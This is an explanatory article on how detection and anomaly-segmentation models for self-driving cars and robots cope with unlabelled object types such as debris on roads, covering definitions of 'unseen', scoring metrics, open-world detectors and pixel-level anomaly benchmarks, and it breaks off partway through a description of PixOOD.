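# How driving and robot perception models handle object types they were never trained on

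## What it means for an object type to be unseen

Self-driving cars and many robots rely on perception models, which are programs that learn from example images or laser scans to pick out the objects around the machine. The examples usually carry labels from a fixed list of object types, such as car, pedestrian and bicycle for a road vehicle, or cup, plate and drawer for a kitchen robot. Every list leaves out a long tail of rare objects. Each is unlikely to appear on any given day, but the machine will encounter some of them eventually.

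A mattress lying on a motorway belongs to that tail. In September 2026, an unsecured mattress fell from a trailer on a federal road in southern Germany (*Matratze fällt von Anhänger*, Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026). A motorcyclist behind it braked hard, fell, and slid into a car that was also avoiding the mattress. The AAA Foundation estimated in *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) that debris of all kinds contributed to about 53,000 police-reported crashes and 72 deaths a year in the United States between 2018 and 2023. The report lists sofas and mattresses among typical fallen cargo.

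### Five steps from noticing to acting

A car approaching the mattress must do five things: notice that something is there, locate it (how far away, how wide, in which lane), name it, predict how it will move, and act by braking, steering round it or driving on. It can succeed at one step and still fail at the next.

Software that scores a whole camera frame for unfamiliarity can raise an alarm without locating the object that caused it. A laser scanner can measure a low shape in the lane quite precisely without identifying it. Even if the system identifies the object as a mattress, that label doesn't establish whether it will stay put or lift in the slipstream of the next lorry.

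Naming an object does not determine how the car should respond to it either. In *VOLA*, which presents a method for predicting how a car should treat each part of an image, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, works with costs and constraints. These include whether the car can enter a region and how bad a collision there would be. Engineers have usually built in these values for cars and pedestrians, but not for mattresses. An "unknown" label does not provide them, since a deer and a mattress may both receive it. In *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025) explain that a car should yield to an unknown animal but steer around unknown debris.

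Even with all of that, the car can choose badly, because trying to avoid an object has its own dangers. The AAA Foundation estimates that crashes following an attempt to avoid an object made up roughly a tenth of debris crashes but 49% of the deaths. These figures leave out drivers who swerved without crashing, so they don't show that hitting the object is the better choice.

The steps apply to robots too, except that predicting movement means predicting what an object will do when the robot's gripper touches it. Suppose a robot arm has to clear a worktop that holds a waffle iron, an object its training never covered. The robot may name the waffle iron correctly and still lift it by the lid, which swings open. A system can also act correctly without naming the object, as when a car brakes for any solid shape in its lane.

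### How a perception model learns its classes

A detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence score. Developers train it on images in which people have already drawn the correct boxes. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) describes this training data as a set of images, each with a list of boxes defined by their coordinates and a class number from 1 to C. A formula called the loss measures how far the detector's boxes are from the human ones, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. Classes 1 to C are the known classes, which have labels in the training data. Anything else is an unknown object. Standard training doesn't reward the detector for finding one, and it treats unlabelled objects in the training images as background. A segmentation model works on the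 same principle but assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

Developers build most recent systems by fine-tuning a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a smaller collection of driving scenes or robot demonstrations. A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on both images and text, often hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. CLIP, an influential early example from OpenAI, learned to turn a picture and its caption into similar lists of numbers, so a user can compare a new picture with any class name. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the model has had no training examples labelled for the category or task being tested. The category may still have appeared in the pretraining data, so an "unseen" object type is not necessarily new to the model.

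### Three senses of "unseen"

An object type may be unseen only in the sense that it was never labelled. Nobody drew boxes around mattresses, for example, but the training images may contain plenty of them, on roof racks or in shop windows. COCO-Open, the test set that accompanies Zhang and colleagues' *Beyond Known Objects*, treats the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, as known and every other foreground object as unknown. A traffic cone therefore counts as unknown, although the detector may have been trained on many images containing cones, always as background. *DriveOSS* (2026), a dataset of 52 real driving scenes, is stricter because unknown objects appear only in its validation and test scenes.

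An object is "unknown" if it is missing from a list of known classes, so even a common object can qualify. *SDAC* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated driving dataset, uses car, person, motorcycle and bicycle as its normal classes, which makes an ordinary bus a novelty. BDD-Anomaly, an older dataset reviewed in the same paper, includes motorcycles and bicycles among its anomalies.

An object type may also be absent from the driving or robot data used for fine-tuning. For VOLA, Zhang and colleagues start from Qwen3.5, a VLM pretrained on large-scale image-text data, and train their system on 3,752 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator. They then test it on obstacles missing from those frames, including animals and lost cargo on real roads. The system has had no driving labels for these obstacles, but Qwen3.5's pretraining data almost certainly included deer and mattresses. Success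 on such a test shows that general knowledge from pretraining carries over to driving, not that the system can handle objects that are entirely new to the model. The same applies when a robot built on a web-trained model learns from demonstrations with cups and bowls and then has to handle a waffle iron.

In the strictest sense, an object type is unseen if it appears nowhere in a model's pretraining data. This is probably what most people understand by "never seen before", but researchers can rarely confirm that it holds for models trained on web data.

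Secrecy is part of the problem, because outsiders cannot search training data for an object type if they cannot obtain the data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers each year, lists training data among the topics on which companies disclose least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index also added new indicators and new companies that year.

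Even when training data is public, it is hard to confirm that an object type is absent from it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched five open pretraining datasets for 4,029 concepts. They indexed the words of every caption, ran an automatic tagger over every image, and counted a concept as present where caption and image agreed. For LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, the two steps took about 7,200 and 2,070 hours on single machines. Depending on the dataset, 5% to 36% of the pairs had a caption and an image with no concept in common, and the search can also miss objects. Because a concept with a count of zero may still be in the data, Udandarao and colleagues left such concepts out of their main plots.

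*Reproducible Vision-Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre-Training* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collects 674 concepts whose names do not occur in the text of LAION-400M, which was possible only because LAION is public. The check covers only the text, so it would miss a photograph of a rare regional garment captioned "my sister at the wedding". It therefore shows that the model was never trained on the object paired with its name, but the model may still have been trained on images of the object.

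One way around these problems is to invent the objects. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 30 objects meant to resemble nothing in the real world, and gave them made-up names. These objects are about as close to new as anyone can get with a web-trained model, but the generator learned from existing pictures, so their surfaces and parts may well be familiar. The images are also public now, so later web crawls may bring them into training data, a problem that older benchmarks have too.

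When a developer reports that a web-trained system handled unseen objects, readers can safely assume only that the objects were absent from the labels or the fine-tuning data, unless the developer shows that they were absent from all of its training data.

### New category or new appearance

A perception model can fail on a truck lying on its side across two lanes at night as badly as on a mattress it has no class for. If "truck" is one of the model's classes, though, the truck is a known object in a new pose, place or light. Both situations are usually called out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that the input differs from the training data in a way that matters for the task, so the term doesn't distinguish unknown objects from known objects in new conditions.

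Researchers call a change of categories semantic shift and a change of appearance covariate shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines both formally. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images x changes, but P(y|x), the probability of a label y given the image, does not. For example, the pictures may be darker or foggier, but a truck is still labeled a truck. Under semantic shift, none of the labels in the test set appear in the training set.

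The model should also respond differently to the two objects, labeling the overturned truck "truck" and the mattress "unknown". *COOkeD* (2025) defines the task this way: an OOD detector should flag new classes but not familiar ones, even in odd lighting. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) allows for a second alarm for unfamiliar conditions, since a car's model may perform worse at night even if it was trained on every category around it. Both alarms seem useful for a vehicle, as long as nobody confuses them.

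People do confuse new object types with unusual examples of known types, partly because the distinction depends on the model's label list. The survey *Forging Spatial Intelligence* (2025) lists both "overturned truck" and "debris" as examples of novel objects. The truck could be a new category only for a model without a truck class, while the debris could be new even for a model that has one. In the opening example in *SDAC*, a model without a bus class labels an overturned white bus as background buildings. Nobody can tell from that picture alone whether the missing label or the unusual pose caused the mistake.

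Test sets often combine new classes with a change in appearance. *COOkeD* notes that in what the field calls far-OOD benchmarks, this change is marked and makes the new classes easier to spot. A method can then do well without distinguishing categories at all. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that methods intended to find new classes had for some time relied mostly on changes in appearance. On the road, such a method might flag rain on the lens but miss a mattress in good light.

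To separate the effect of a new object type from the effect of a new visual style, a test has to vary one at a time. *ImageNet-OOD* provides a dataset whose new classes match the style of the training images as closely as its makers could manage. In VOLA, Zhang and colleagues test visual shift and new objects separately, though the separation is imperfect. One test places new objects inside the simulator that supplied the training frames, which isolates novelty fairly well. Another uses photographs of real roads, where both the objects and the look of the whole scene are new.

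### How researchers score perception

The usual measures test noticing, locating and naming, but not the other two steps, prediction and action.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around the mattress is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 50 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 150 × 100 = 15,000 pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A benchmark sets a threshold above which a box counts as correct. This box would count as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

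Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If a test contains 10 unknown objects and the detector draws 8 boxes, of which 6 match an object, precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and recall is 6/10 = 0.6. A detector with low recall misses obstacles, while one with low precision raises false alarms that may make a car brake unnecessarily. With unknown objects, precision depends heavily on how thoroughly people labelled the test images, because a correct box around something the annotators skipped counts as an error. When Zhang and colleagues relabelled an existing test set of about 900 images to make COCO-Open, the number of marked unknown objects rose from 433 to 1,853.

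Average precision (AP) combines the two measures across all confidence levels. For example, a detector might draw 5 boxes in a test with 4 real objects. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, and the detector misses the fourth object. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed object counts as zero. AP is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69, though benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth this calculation. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, and many benchmarks also average it over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

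The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is a common metric for models that score every pixel for unfamiliarity. The tester lowers the alarm threshold until the model flags 95% of the anomalous pixels, then measures the share of ordinary pixels it also flags. A lower FPR95 is better. Suppose an image has 1,000 mattress pixels and 99,000 ordinary ones, and at the threshold that catches 950 of the mattress pixels, the model also flags 4,950 ordinary ones. FPR95 is 4,950/99,000, or 5%. Even at that rate, only 950 of the 5,900 flagged pixels, about one in six, belong to the mattress.

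## How detectors with a fixed label list treat unknown objects

If a detector's fixed list of classes doesn't include mattresses, it will either label a mattress as a class on the list or leave it out of its output. The outcome depends on a few numerical steps between the image and the final list of boxes.

### From image to boxes

Much of the work on unknown objects starts from the detector introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (2015). A neural network first turns the image into a grid of features, which are lists of numbers that describe each region. As *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) explains, a region proposal network then lays candidate boxes of several sizes and shapes over the grid. It gives each box an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to contain an object of any class, and adjusts the box's edges to fit better. For each of the highest-scoring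 boxes, the detector computes a raw score for each known class and one for background.

A function called softmax turns these raw scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. The detector drops every box whose best class is background or whose confidence falls below a threshold, say 0.5. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident one and deletes those that overlap it heavily. Many detectors also cap their output, often at 100 boxes per image.

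Suppose a detector has the classes car, truck and pedestrian, and the car carrying it encounters a mattress twice, once standing on its edge against a barrier and once flat on the road. With made-up scores, the results might be:

| | Car | Truck | Pedestrian | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On its edge, raw score | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| On its edge, probability | 4% | 83% | 2% | 11% |
| Flat, raw score | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
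| Flat, probability | 3% | 5% | 2% | 91% |

In one example, the detector labels an upright mattress as a truck with 83% confidence. The mattress is a pale rectangle that looks a bit like the back of a truck. The detector does not report a second mattress that is lying flat. Even with the wrong label, the planner can still register the upright mattress as an obstacle, though it may predict that the mattress will move like a truck.

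The 83% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Subtracting 3 from all four scores would lower the raw score for "truck" from 4 to 1, but the detector would still report a truck with 83% confidence.

Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, cite earlier tests by Dhamija and colleagues in which leading detectors often gave unknown objects a known label with very high probability. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, trained a detector on 20 classes with no "none of these" option. It put a box on 67.3% of the unknown objects in the test and labeled each one with the known class that scored highest. When it boxed a truck, which was not one of the 20 classes, it chose "car" 66% of the time.

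### Why training turns unlabelled objects into background

Training treats unlabelled objects as background, so the loss penalises the detector for putting a box around an unlabelled mattress on a roof rack. Joseph and colleagues point out that this makes detection harder than classifying whole images, because the detector's training images often contained unknown objects, which it learned to ignore. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) proposes changing the loss so that a missing label no longer counts as proof that no object is there.

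Datasets leave some objects unlabelled even when their class is on the list. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people search four well-known datasets again for objects of the classes on each dataset's list. In the 5,000 validation images of COCO, the number of labelled objects rose by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. In KITTI, a set of street scenes, it rose by 60%, partly because the new annotators also labelled regions that the original ones had marked "don't care".

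Most of the missing objects were small or hard to identify. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class most annotators agreed on, the missing objects equalled 7.3% of the original labels in COCO and 2.4% in KITTI. These figures are less alarming, but the height limit can also exclude distant obstacles on a motorway, which look small in the image.

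### Open-world detection

Joseph and colleagues proposed open-world detection, a task in which a detector must recognise its known classes and mark other objects as "unknown". A person then looks through the unknowns, picks some new classes and labels examples, and the developer updates the detector without retraining it from scratch. The cycle repeats with the longer list of classes.

The benchmark now usually called M-OWODB starts with the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, an older photo dataset, and adds the other 60 COCO classes in three rounds of 20. Each class counts as unknown until it is added.

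Training a detector to output "unknown" is hard when nobody has labelled any unknown objects. ORE, the method that Joseph and colleagues proposed with the task, generates its own labels, known as pseudo-labels. It takes the boxes with the highest objectness scores that don't overlap a labelled object and trains the detector to call them "unknown". ORE also pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster, so that an unfamiliar object's features are more likely to fall outside the clusters.

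To separate known from unknown objects, ORE computes a quantity called free energy from the raw scores g₁ to g_C of the C known classes:

E = −T · log(e^(g₁/T) + … + e^(g_C/T))

T is a constant called the temperature. Energy reflects the overall level of the scores, which softmax ignores. With T = 1, the upright mattress has known-class scores of 1, 4 and 0 and an energy of about −4.07. Subtracting 3 from every score leaves the softmax result at 83% but raises the energy to −1.07. High energy means no known class fits well, which suggests an unknown object.

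ORE's energy step learns to separate known from unknown objects using a validation set with labelled unknowns, even though the task is supposed to be done without such labels. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) notes that ORE also continues training on this set. Without that extra training, its mAP on known classes fell from 58.45% to 53.96%, and it marked many known objects as unknown. Later comparisons usually leave out the energy step, and ORE then finds only 4.9% of the unknown objects in the first round of M-OWODB.

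OW-DETR, from 2022, chooses its pseudo-labels differently. It builds on Deformable DETR, a detector that replaces the grid of candidate boxes with a fixed number of queries, each of which produces one box. OW-DETR takes the boxes that match no labelled object, selects the five where the network's features respond most strongly, and labels them unknown. It labels five boxes in every image, however many unknown objects the image contains. Its recall of unknowns in the first round was 7.5%.

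Zohar, Wang and Yeung (2022), in *PROB*, dropped pseudo-labels and tried to learn what objects have in common. Their method describes each box with a list of 256 numbers, q, and fits a single bell-shaped distribution to these lists, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The objectness of a box is

exp(−(q − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (q − μ)),

which equals 1 at the mean and falls towards 0 with distance. With a single number instead of 256, a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, a box at 7 would score e⁻¹, or 0.37, and a box at 11 almost nothing. Training pulls labelled objects towards the mean and doesn't push anything away, so it never punishes the detector for an unlabelled mattress. PROB then multiplies the class probabilities by the objectness.

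PROB relies on unknown objects resembling known ones more than they resemble background. It worked better than OW-DETR, which uses pseudo-labels. In the first round, PROB found 19.4% of unknown objects, and its mAP on known classes was 59.5%, against 59.2% for OW-DETR. When Zohar and colleagues removed the training term that pulls object features towards their mean, recall of unknowns rose slightly, to 21.1%. This was only because the objectness scores had become random and the detector was marking patches of background as unknown. Its mAP on known classes fell to 39.3%. Recall of unknowns is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on known classes.

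### Adding a class without losing the old ones

Once someone has labelled the mattresses, the detector has to learn the new class. Training on the new examples alone erases much of what it learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. When Joseph and colleagues trained an ordinary Faster R-CNN on the second 20 classes, its mAP on the first 20 dropped from 56.2% to 4.1%.

The usual remedy is to store a few examples of every class and train the detector on this balanced set after each round. With at least 50 stored objects per class, the ordinary detector recovered to 51.1% on the old classes, and ORE reached 52.4%. Even with 10 per class, ORE reached 46.8%. Storing 100 didn't improve results on the old classes any further, and it increased the number of unknown objects that ORE misclassified as known from 7,772 to 11,065.

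Detectors can also perform poorly on newly added classes. In a smaller test, Zohar and colleagues trained PROB on 19 classes and then added televisions. Its average precision was 73.9% over the old classes but only 48.5% for televisions. NEST, a method from 2026, later scored 74.5% over the old classes and 72.5% for televisions on the same test.

A person has to choose and label the new classes, so this cycle does not run while the car is driving. A car that encounters its first mattress today will not learn to recognize mattresses until its developer has collected examples and updated the software.

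### Reading objectness from an ordinary detector

These open-world detectors take a long time to train, about 140 GPU-hours for PROB and 323 for OW-DETR in one comparison. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang and colleagues ask whether an ordinary detector already contains the information needed to find unknown objects. Their method, NAN-SPOT, adds a small module to a Deformable DETR already trained on all 80 COCO classes. The detector itself stays unchanged, and the module takes a minute or two to train.

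The module uses a measure called the negative-aware norm (NAN), calculated from the numbers z₁ to z_d that the detector's last hidden layer produces for each box:

NAN = (|z₁| + … + |z_d|) / (number of entries above zero)

NAN is the sum of the absolute values in a list of numbers, divided by how many of the numbers are above zero. For the list (2, 0, 4, −1), it is 7 divided by 2, or 3.5. Other researchers had designed NAN to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues found that in a detector, it tends to be higher for objects of any kind than for background.

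NAN alone separated unknown objects from background better than the detector's confidence did (a distance of 0.195 between the two sets of scores, against 0.126), but it was worse at separating known objects from background. It also gave high scores to tiny fragments and to boxes along the edge of the image. NAN-SPOT therefore feeds NAN, the confidence, the size of the box and its distance from the image edges into a standard classifier such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees. This raised the distance between unknown objects and background to 0.538. NAN-SPOT keeps the known class of any box with high confidence and labels a box "unknown" if it has low confidence but high objectness.

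To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built COCO-Open from an existing dataset, COCO-Mixed. They removed ambiguous pictures, such as a bowl of soup where each piece of vegetable might count as an object, and labelled the rest more thoroughly, which more than quadrupled the number of labelled unknown objects. A second annotator checked the work.

| Method on COCO-Open | Unknown objects found | mAP, known classes | Unknowns given a known label |
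|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 13.5% | 45.7% | 3,755 |
| PROB | 37.6% | 48.4% | 1,855 |
| NAN-SPOT (random forest) | 39.2% | 49.3% | 308 |

These scores average over strict and loose overlap thresholds, so they aren't comparable with the M-OWODB scores. The fuller labels made the test harder, and NAN-SPOT's recall on COCO-Mixed was 48.1%.

NAN-SPOT's recall is only slightly higher than PROB's, and the comparison is not quite fair because NAN-SPOT's module learned from about 400 images with labelled unknown objects, which the other methods did not have. NAN itself contributes little, since the module still found 37.4% of the unknowns without it. The gain in the last column is more convincing, as NAN-SPOT gave unknown objects a known label about a sixth as often as PROB did.

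### Unknown objects lost at the last step

*NEST* also starts from the idea that the detector has already found most of the unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues took a detector with 20 known classes, added a "not known" output, and traced what happened to each of 15,704 unknown test objects. For 61.1% of them, the detector drew a well-fitting box and marked it "not known", but then discarded that box when choosing its final 100. Only 0.52% of the unknown objects appeared in the output.

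Recall was low because the ranking put the highest "not known" probabilities first. That label covers both background and unknown objects, but it fits background better. A stretch of empty road resembles no known class, while an unknown object such as a zebra can resemble a known one such as a horse. The median "not known" probability was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects, so background filled the top places in the ranking. Reversing the order raised recall from 0.52% to 37.6%.

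NEST improves on this with a ranker that predicts how well a box fits an object. For each box i that overlaps a labelled object with an IoU above 0.3, training minimises the average of

|sᵢ − IoUᵢ|,

where sᵢ is the ranker's score. The loss ignores all other boxes, including those on unlabelled objects, so the ranker doesn't learn to score them low. What makes a box fit a dog well should also apply to a zebra. With the ranker, recall reached 43.5%.

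Some of NEST's improvement comes from marking more boxes as unknown. On a version of the benchmark with shuffled classes, NEST found 42.5% of unknown objects in the first round, while OrthogonalDet, a 2024 method, found 14.4%. When Zhang and colleagues limited NEST to as many unknown boxes as OrthogonalDet marked, about 12 per image, it found 20.7%.

NEST also tries to assign each unknown object it finds to a broader group, such as "animal" or "furniture". This would help a planner distinguish a deer from a mattress. In the third round, when 60 classes were known, it chose the right group for about half of the unknown objects it had found. It found and correctly grouped about 27% of all unknown objects, including those it missed.

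### Separate energies for known and unknown

In ORE, high energy means only that a box fits no known class, which is also true of background. *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (Heo, Park and Park, 2026) presents DEUS, which also uses energy but changes what it measures by giving unknown objects their own region of feature space.

It fixes 128 directions in this space, all at equal angles to one another, and reserves 64 for known and 64 for unknown objects. For a box with features f, the known score is

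s_k = log(e^(w₁·f) + … + e^(w₆₄·f)),

where w₁ to w₆₄ are the known directions. The unknown score s_u uses the other 64. Training pushes s_u − s_k below −m for labelled objects and above m for pseudo-labelled unknowns, where m is a chosen margin. Background should end up near the boundary, with similar scores on both sides.

DEUS still depends on pseudo-labels, so it can learn only from the unknown objects that the detector itself identifies. But in the first round of M-OWODB, adding the two energies to the base detector raised recall of unknowns from 36.8% to 65.1%, while mAP on known classes stayed at about 66%.

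DEUS also addresses forgetting. During training on stored examples, it splits the classifier into old and new classes and applies a penalty when the old-class half responds more strongly to a new-class object than the new-class half does, or vice versa. This raised mAP over the 80 classes from 43.5% to 46.0% after all four rounds.

The table gives recall on unknown objects and mAP on known classes for M-OWODB, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The first four rows come from the comparisons in *PROB* and *NEST*. The last two come from Heo and colleagues, who reran PROB after correcting duplicated annotations in the benchmark.

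| Method | Round 1: unknown recall | Round 1: known mAP | Round 3: unknown recall | Round 3: known mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE, without energy step | 4.9% | 56.0% | 3.9% | 29.7% |
| OW-DETR | 7.5% | 59.2% | 5.7% | 30.8% |
| PROB | 19.4% | 59.5% | 19.6% | 36.0% |
| NEST | 43.5% | 62.4% | 36.4% | 41.9% |
| PROB, rerun | 28.3% | 66.4% | 29.3% | 44.2% |
| DEUS | 65.1% | 66.2% | 69.0% | 50.1% |

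The table does not establish that DEUS is better than NEST. PROB gained nearly nine points of recall in the rerun, so the two groups' figures aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues also left DEUS out of their comparison because it keeps a varying number of boxes per image, while NEST keeps 100. False alarms don't lower recall, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a detector could reach almost full recall on unknown objects by covering the image with a dense grid of boxes marked "unknown".

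Detectors have become better at finding unknown objects since 2021 without getting worse at detecting known classes. But even the higher-scoring detectors still miss about a third of the unknown objects.

### What counts as an object

Since incomplete labels make precision unreliable for unknown objects, researchers mostly report recall, which doesn't count false alarms. In one test, NEST found 37.2% of the labelled unknown objects but marked about 53 boxes per image as unknown, when each image contained little more than one labelled unknown object. Some of those boxes were surely on real objects, but there were too many for a car to brake for every one.

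More careful labelling, as in COCO-Open, solves only part of the problem, because people disagree about what to label. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024) ask in *Open-set object detection* whether trees and buildings are objects or background, and whether a person's clothes are separate objects. They propose counting an object as unknown only if it shares a broader category with a known class. If "car" is a known class, an unlisted kind of vehicle counts as an unknown object, while a detection outside the broader categories of all known classes counts as an error.

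They applied this rule to 228,153 road images, with 50 known and 113 unknown classes, and kept every image containing an unknown object out of the training set. The usual benchmarks don't exclude such images. Many Pascal VOC training images contain unlabelled objects from the 60 "unknown" COCO classes, so a method based on pseudo-labels can train on the same classes it will be tested on. *YOLOOC* (2024) makes the same objection and proposes a benchmark in which new classes appear only at test time.

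With clearer labels, Ammar and colleagues could measure average precision for unknown objects, and it was low on the full test set. Their improved version of OW-DETR found 74.5% of the unknown objects but had an average precision of only 3.1% for them. OpenDet, which learns compact clusters for the known classes, found 71.5%, with an average precision of 9.3%. OpenDet's average precision was much higher, at 45.4%, on images containing only unknown objects, but real roads have both known and unknown objects.

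Even this test provides little evidence about how detectors treat objects such as mattresses. Ammar and colleagues removed every image containing furniture or other indoor objects, which would exclude a sofa on a motorway. Under their definition of an unknown object, a box around debris would also count as a mistake unless debris belonged to one of the known categories. These choices make the benchmark consistent, but they exclude some of the objects a driver most needs to avoid.

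Everyday photo datasets have other weaknesses as a substitute for road hazards. In the first round of M-OWODB, the unknown classes include zebras, pizzas and toasters. Photographers tend to centre such objects, whereas lost cargo may first appear as a few dark pixels near the horizon. Many of the detectors also start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose classes include zebras and toasters, so these objects are unseen only in the weaker senses. Zebras also closely resemble horses, which are a known class, but a torn strip of lorry tyre has no close match among the known classes.

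There is little direct evidence of how well these methods work on the road. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang and colleagues show a few pictures from CODA, a dataset of unusual road scenes, in which NAN-SPOT marks traffic barriers as unknown while OW-DETR misses some of them and detects a train that isn't there. The paper gives no scores for CODA, so it doesn't show how often NAN-SPOT would miss an obstacle or raise a false alarm.

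## Scoring each pixel for how unfamiliar it looks

Anomaly segmentation scores every pixel by how much it differs from the known classes, then flags those that score above a threshold. A detector, by contrast, has to draw a box around an object to report it, which is awkward for a torn strip of tyre or a heap of sand.

Researchers usually start with a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes with 2,975 training images and 19 classes, including road, sky, car and person. An anomaly is anything that fits none of these classes, such as a mattress or a cow.

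### The test images

LostAndFound, from 2016, has about 1,200 test images of small objects on German roads. Chan, Lis and colleagues point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) that the images show only nine types of object in 13 scenes. LostAndFound also counts children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes includes both. The later Fishyscapes benchmark relabels part of LostAndFound and adds street scenes with objects pasted into them.

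SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks. The anomaly track has 100 pictures from the web, with animals, unusual vehicles and other unfamiliar things anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 327 pictures of objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on the road, and only the road area counts toward its scores. Chan, Lis and colleagues keep the labels private and score submissions on their own server.

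A car's tracking software can't determine how many objects are in a patch from the flagged pixels alone. *OoDIS* (2024) therefore adds outlines of individual objects to both tracks and to the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound.

*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues, 2025) presents ISSU, a larger benchmark from Indian roads. It has 980 still images and 1,140 dashcam frames for testing. The anomalies are on the road or within two metres of it, and include tyres, water tanks, animals, piles of sand and deep potholes. ISSU also has 3,436 training images without anomalies, so researchers can compare models trained on Indian roads with models trained on Cityscapes.

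### Low confidence and pasted-in objects

The simplest anomaly score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. It fails whenever the model is confidently wrong. For example, the upright mattress that got 83% for "truck" would score only 0.17. On the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, this method had an AP of 28.0%, calculated over pixels instead of boxes, and a false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) of 72.0%.

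The model can also be unsure about ordinary things. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that clouds or unusually coloured trees can set off false alarms.

A common remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the model to be unsure about unfamiliar objects. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, describe the usual recipe: developers cut objects out of a collection such as COCO, paste them into street scenes and train the model to treat those pixels as anomalous. One version maximises the entropy of the class probabilities p₁ to p₁₉ on these pixels:

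H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₉ log p₁₉)

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and highest, at about 2.94, when it gives each of the 19 classes about 5%. With this training, AP rose to 85.5% on the anomaly track and 85.1% on the obstacle track.

Pixel-level scores favour large objects, though, so Chan, Lis and colleagues also counted separate regions, treating an obstacle as found if the flagged pixels overlapped it by more than 25%. The entropy method had an FPR95 of only 0.8%, but by the region count on the same images it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles and flagged 151 regions that were not obstacles.

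Outlier exposure also weakens the claim that the test objects are unseen. *OoDIS* lets developers train with COCO objects as stand-ins for anomalies, and COCO includes cows, dogs and sheep. A model may therefore have learned to flag cows before the test.

Another objection, from Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) in *LARAD*, is that the model can learn to detect foreign textures, because a pasted-in object comes from a different photograph. It may then miss a familiar object in a dangerous place, such as a rubbish bin in the driving lane. Mu and colleagues took roadside objects from Cityscapes, placed them on the road in more than 6,000 images and trained their model on the results. Its AP was 96.6% on the anomaly track but 77.8% on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, where a method called PixOOD reached 93.6%. Mu and colleagues attribute the gap to their model's reliance on the layout of the scene,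 which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

### Pixels that no mask covers

Newer segmentation models such as Mask2Former produce a fixed number of masks, often 100, and a set of class probabilities for each mask, rather than classifying each pixel separately. One mask might cover the road surface and have a 98% probability of being "road". The model calculates the evidence for a class at a given pixel by multiplying each mask's strength there by that mask's probability for the class, then adding up the results.

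*RbA* (2022), short for "rejected by all", treats a pixel as anomalous when the evidence is low for every known class, as can happen when the pixel lies outside every mask. For example, a mattress pixel might have evidence of 0.10 for road, 0.05 for truck and almost nothing for the other classes. ORE's energy step similarly relies on low evidence across all known classes.

Masks also tend to cover whole objects, which reduces isolated false alarms. RbA still benefits from outlier exposure. When Laskar and colleagues trained RbA on ISSU's training images and tested it on the stills, outlier exposure cut FPR95 from 73.4% to 3.9%, though it raised AP only from 75.7% to 79.1%.

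### Comparing patches with the training data

PixOOD, introduced in 2024, needs no examples of anomalies. According to *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026), the method divides the image into small square patches and computes features for each with DINOv2, a foundation model trained on unlabeled images. DINOv2 stays frozen, meaning its internal numbers don't change. For each known class, PixOOD stores 1,000 typical feature lists, or prototypes.

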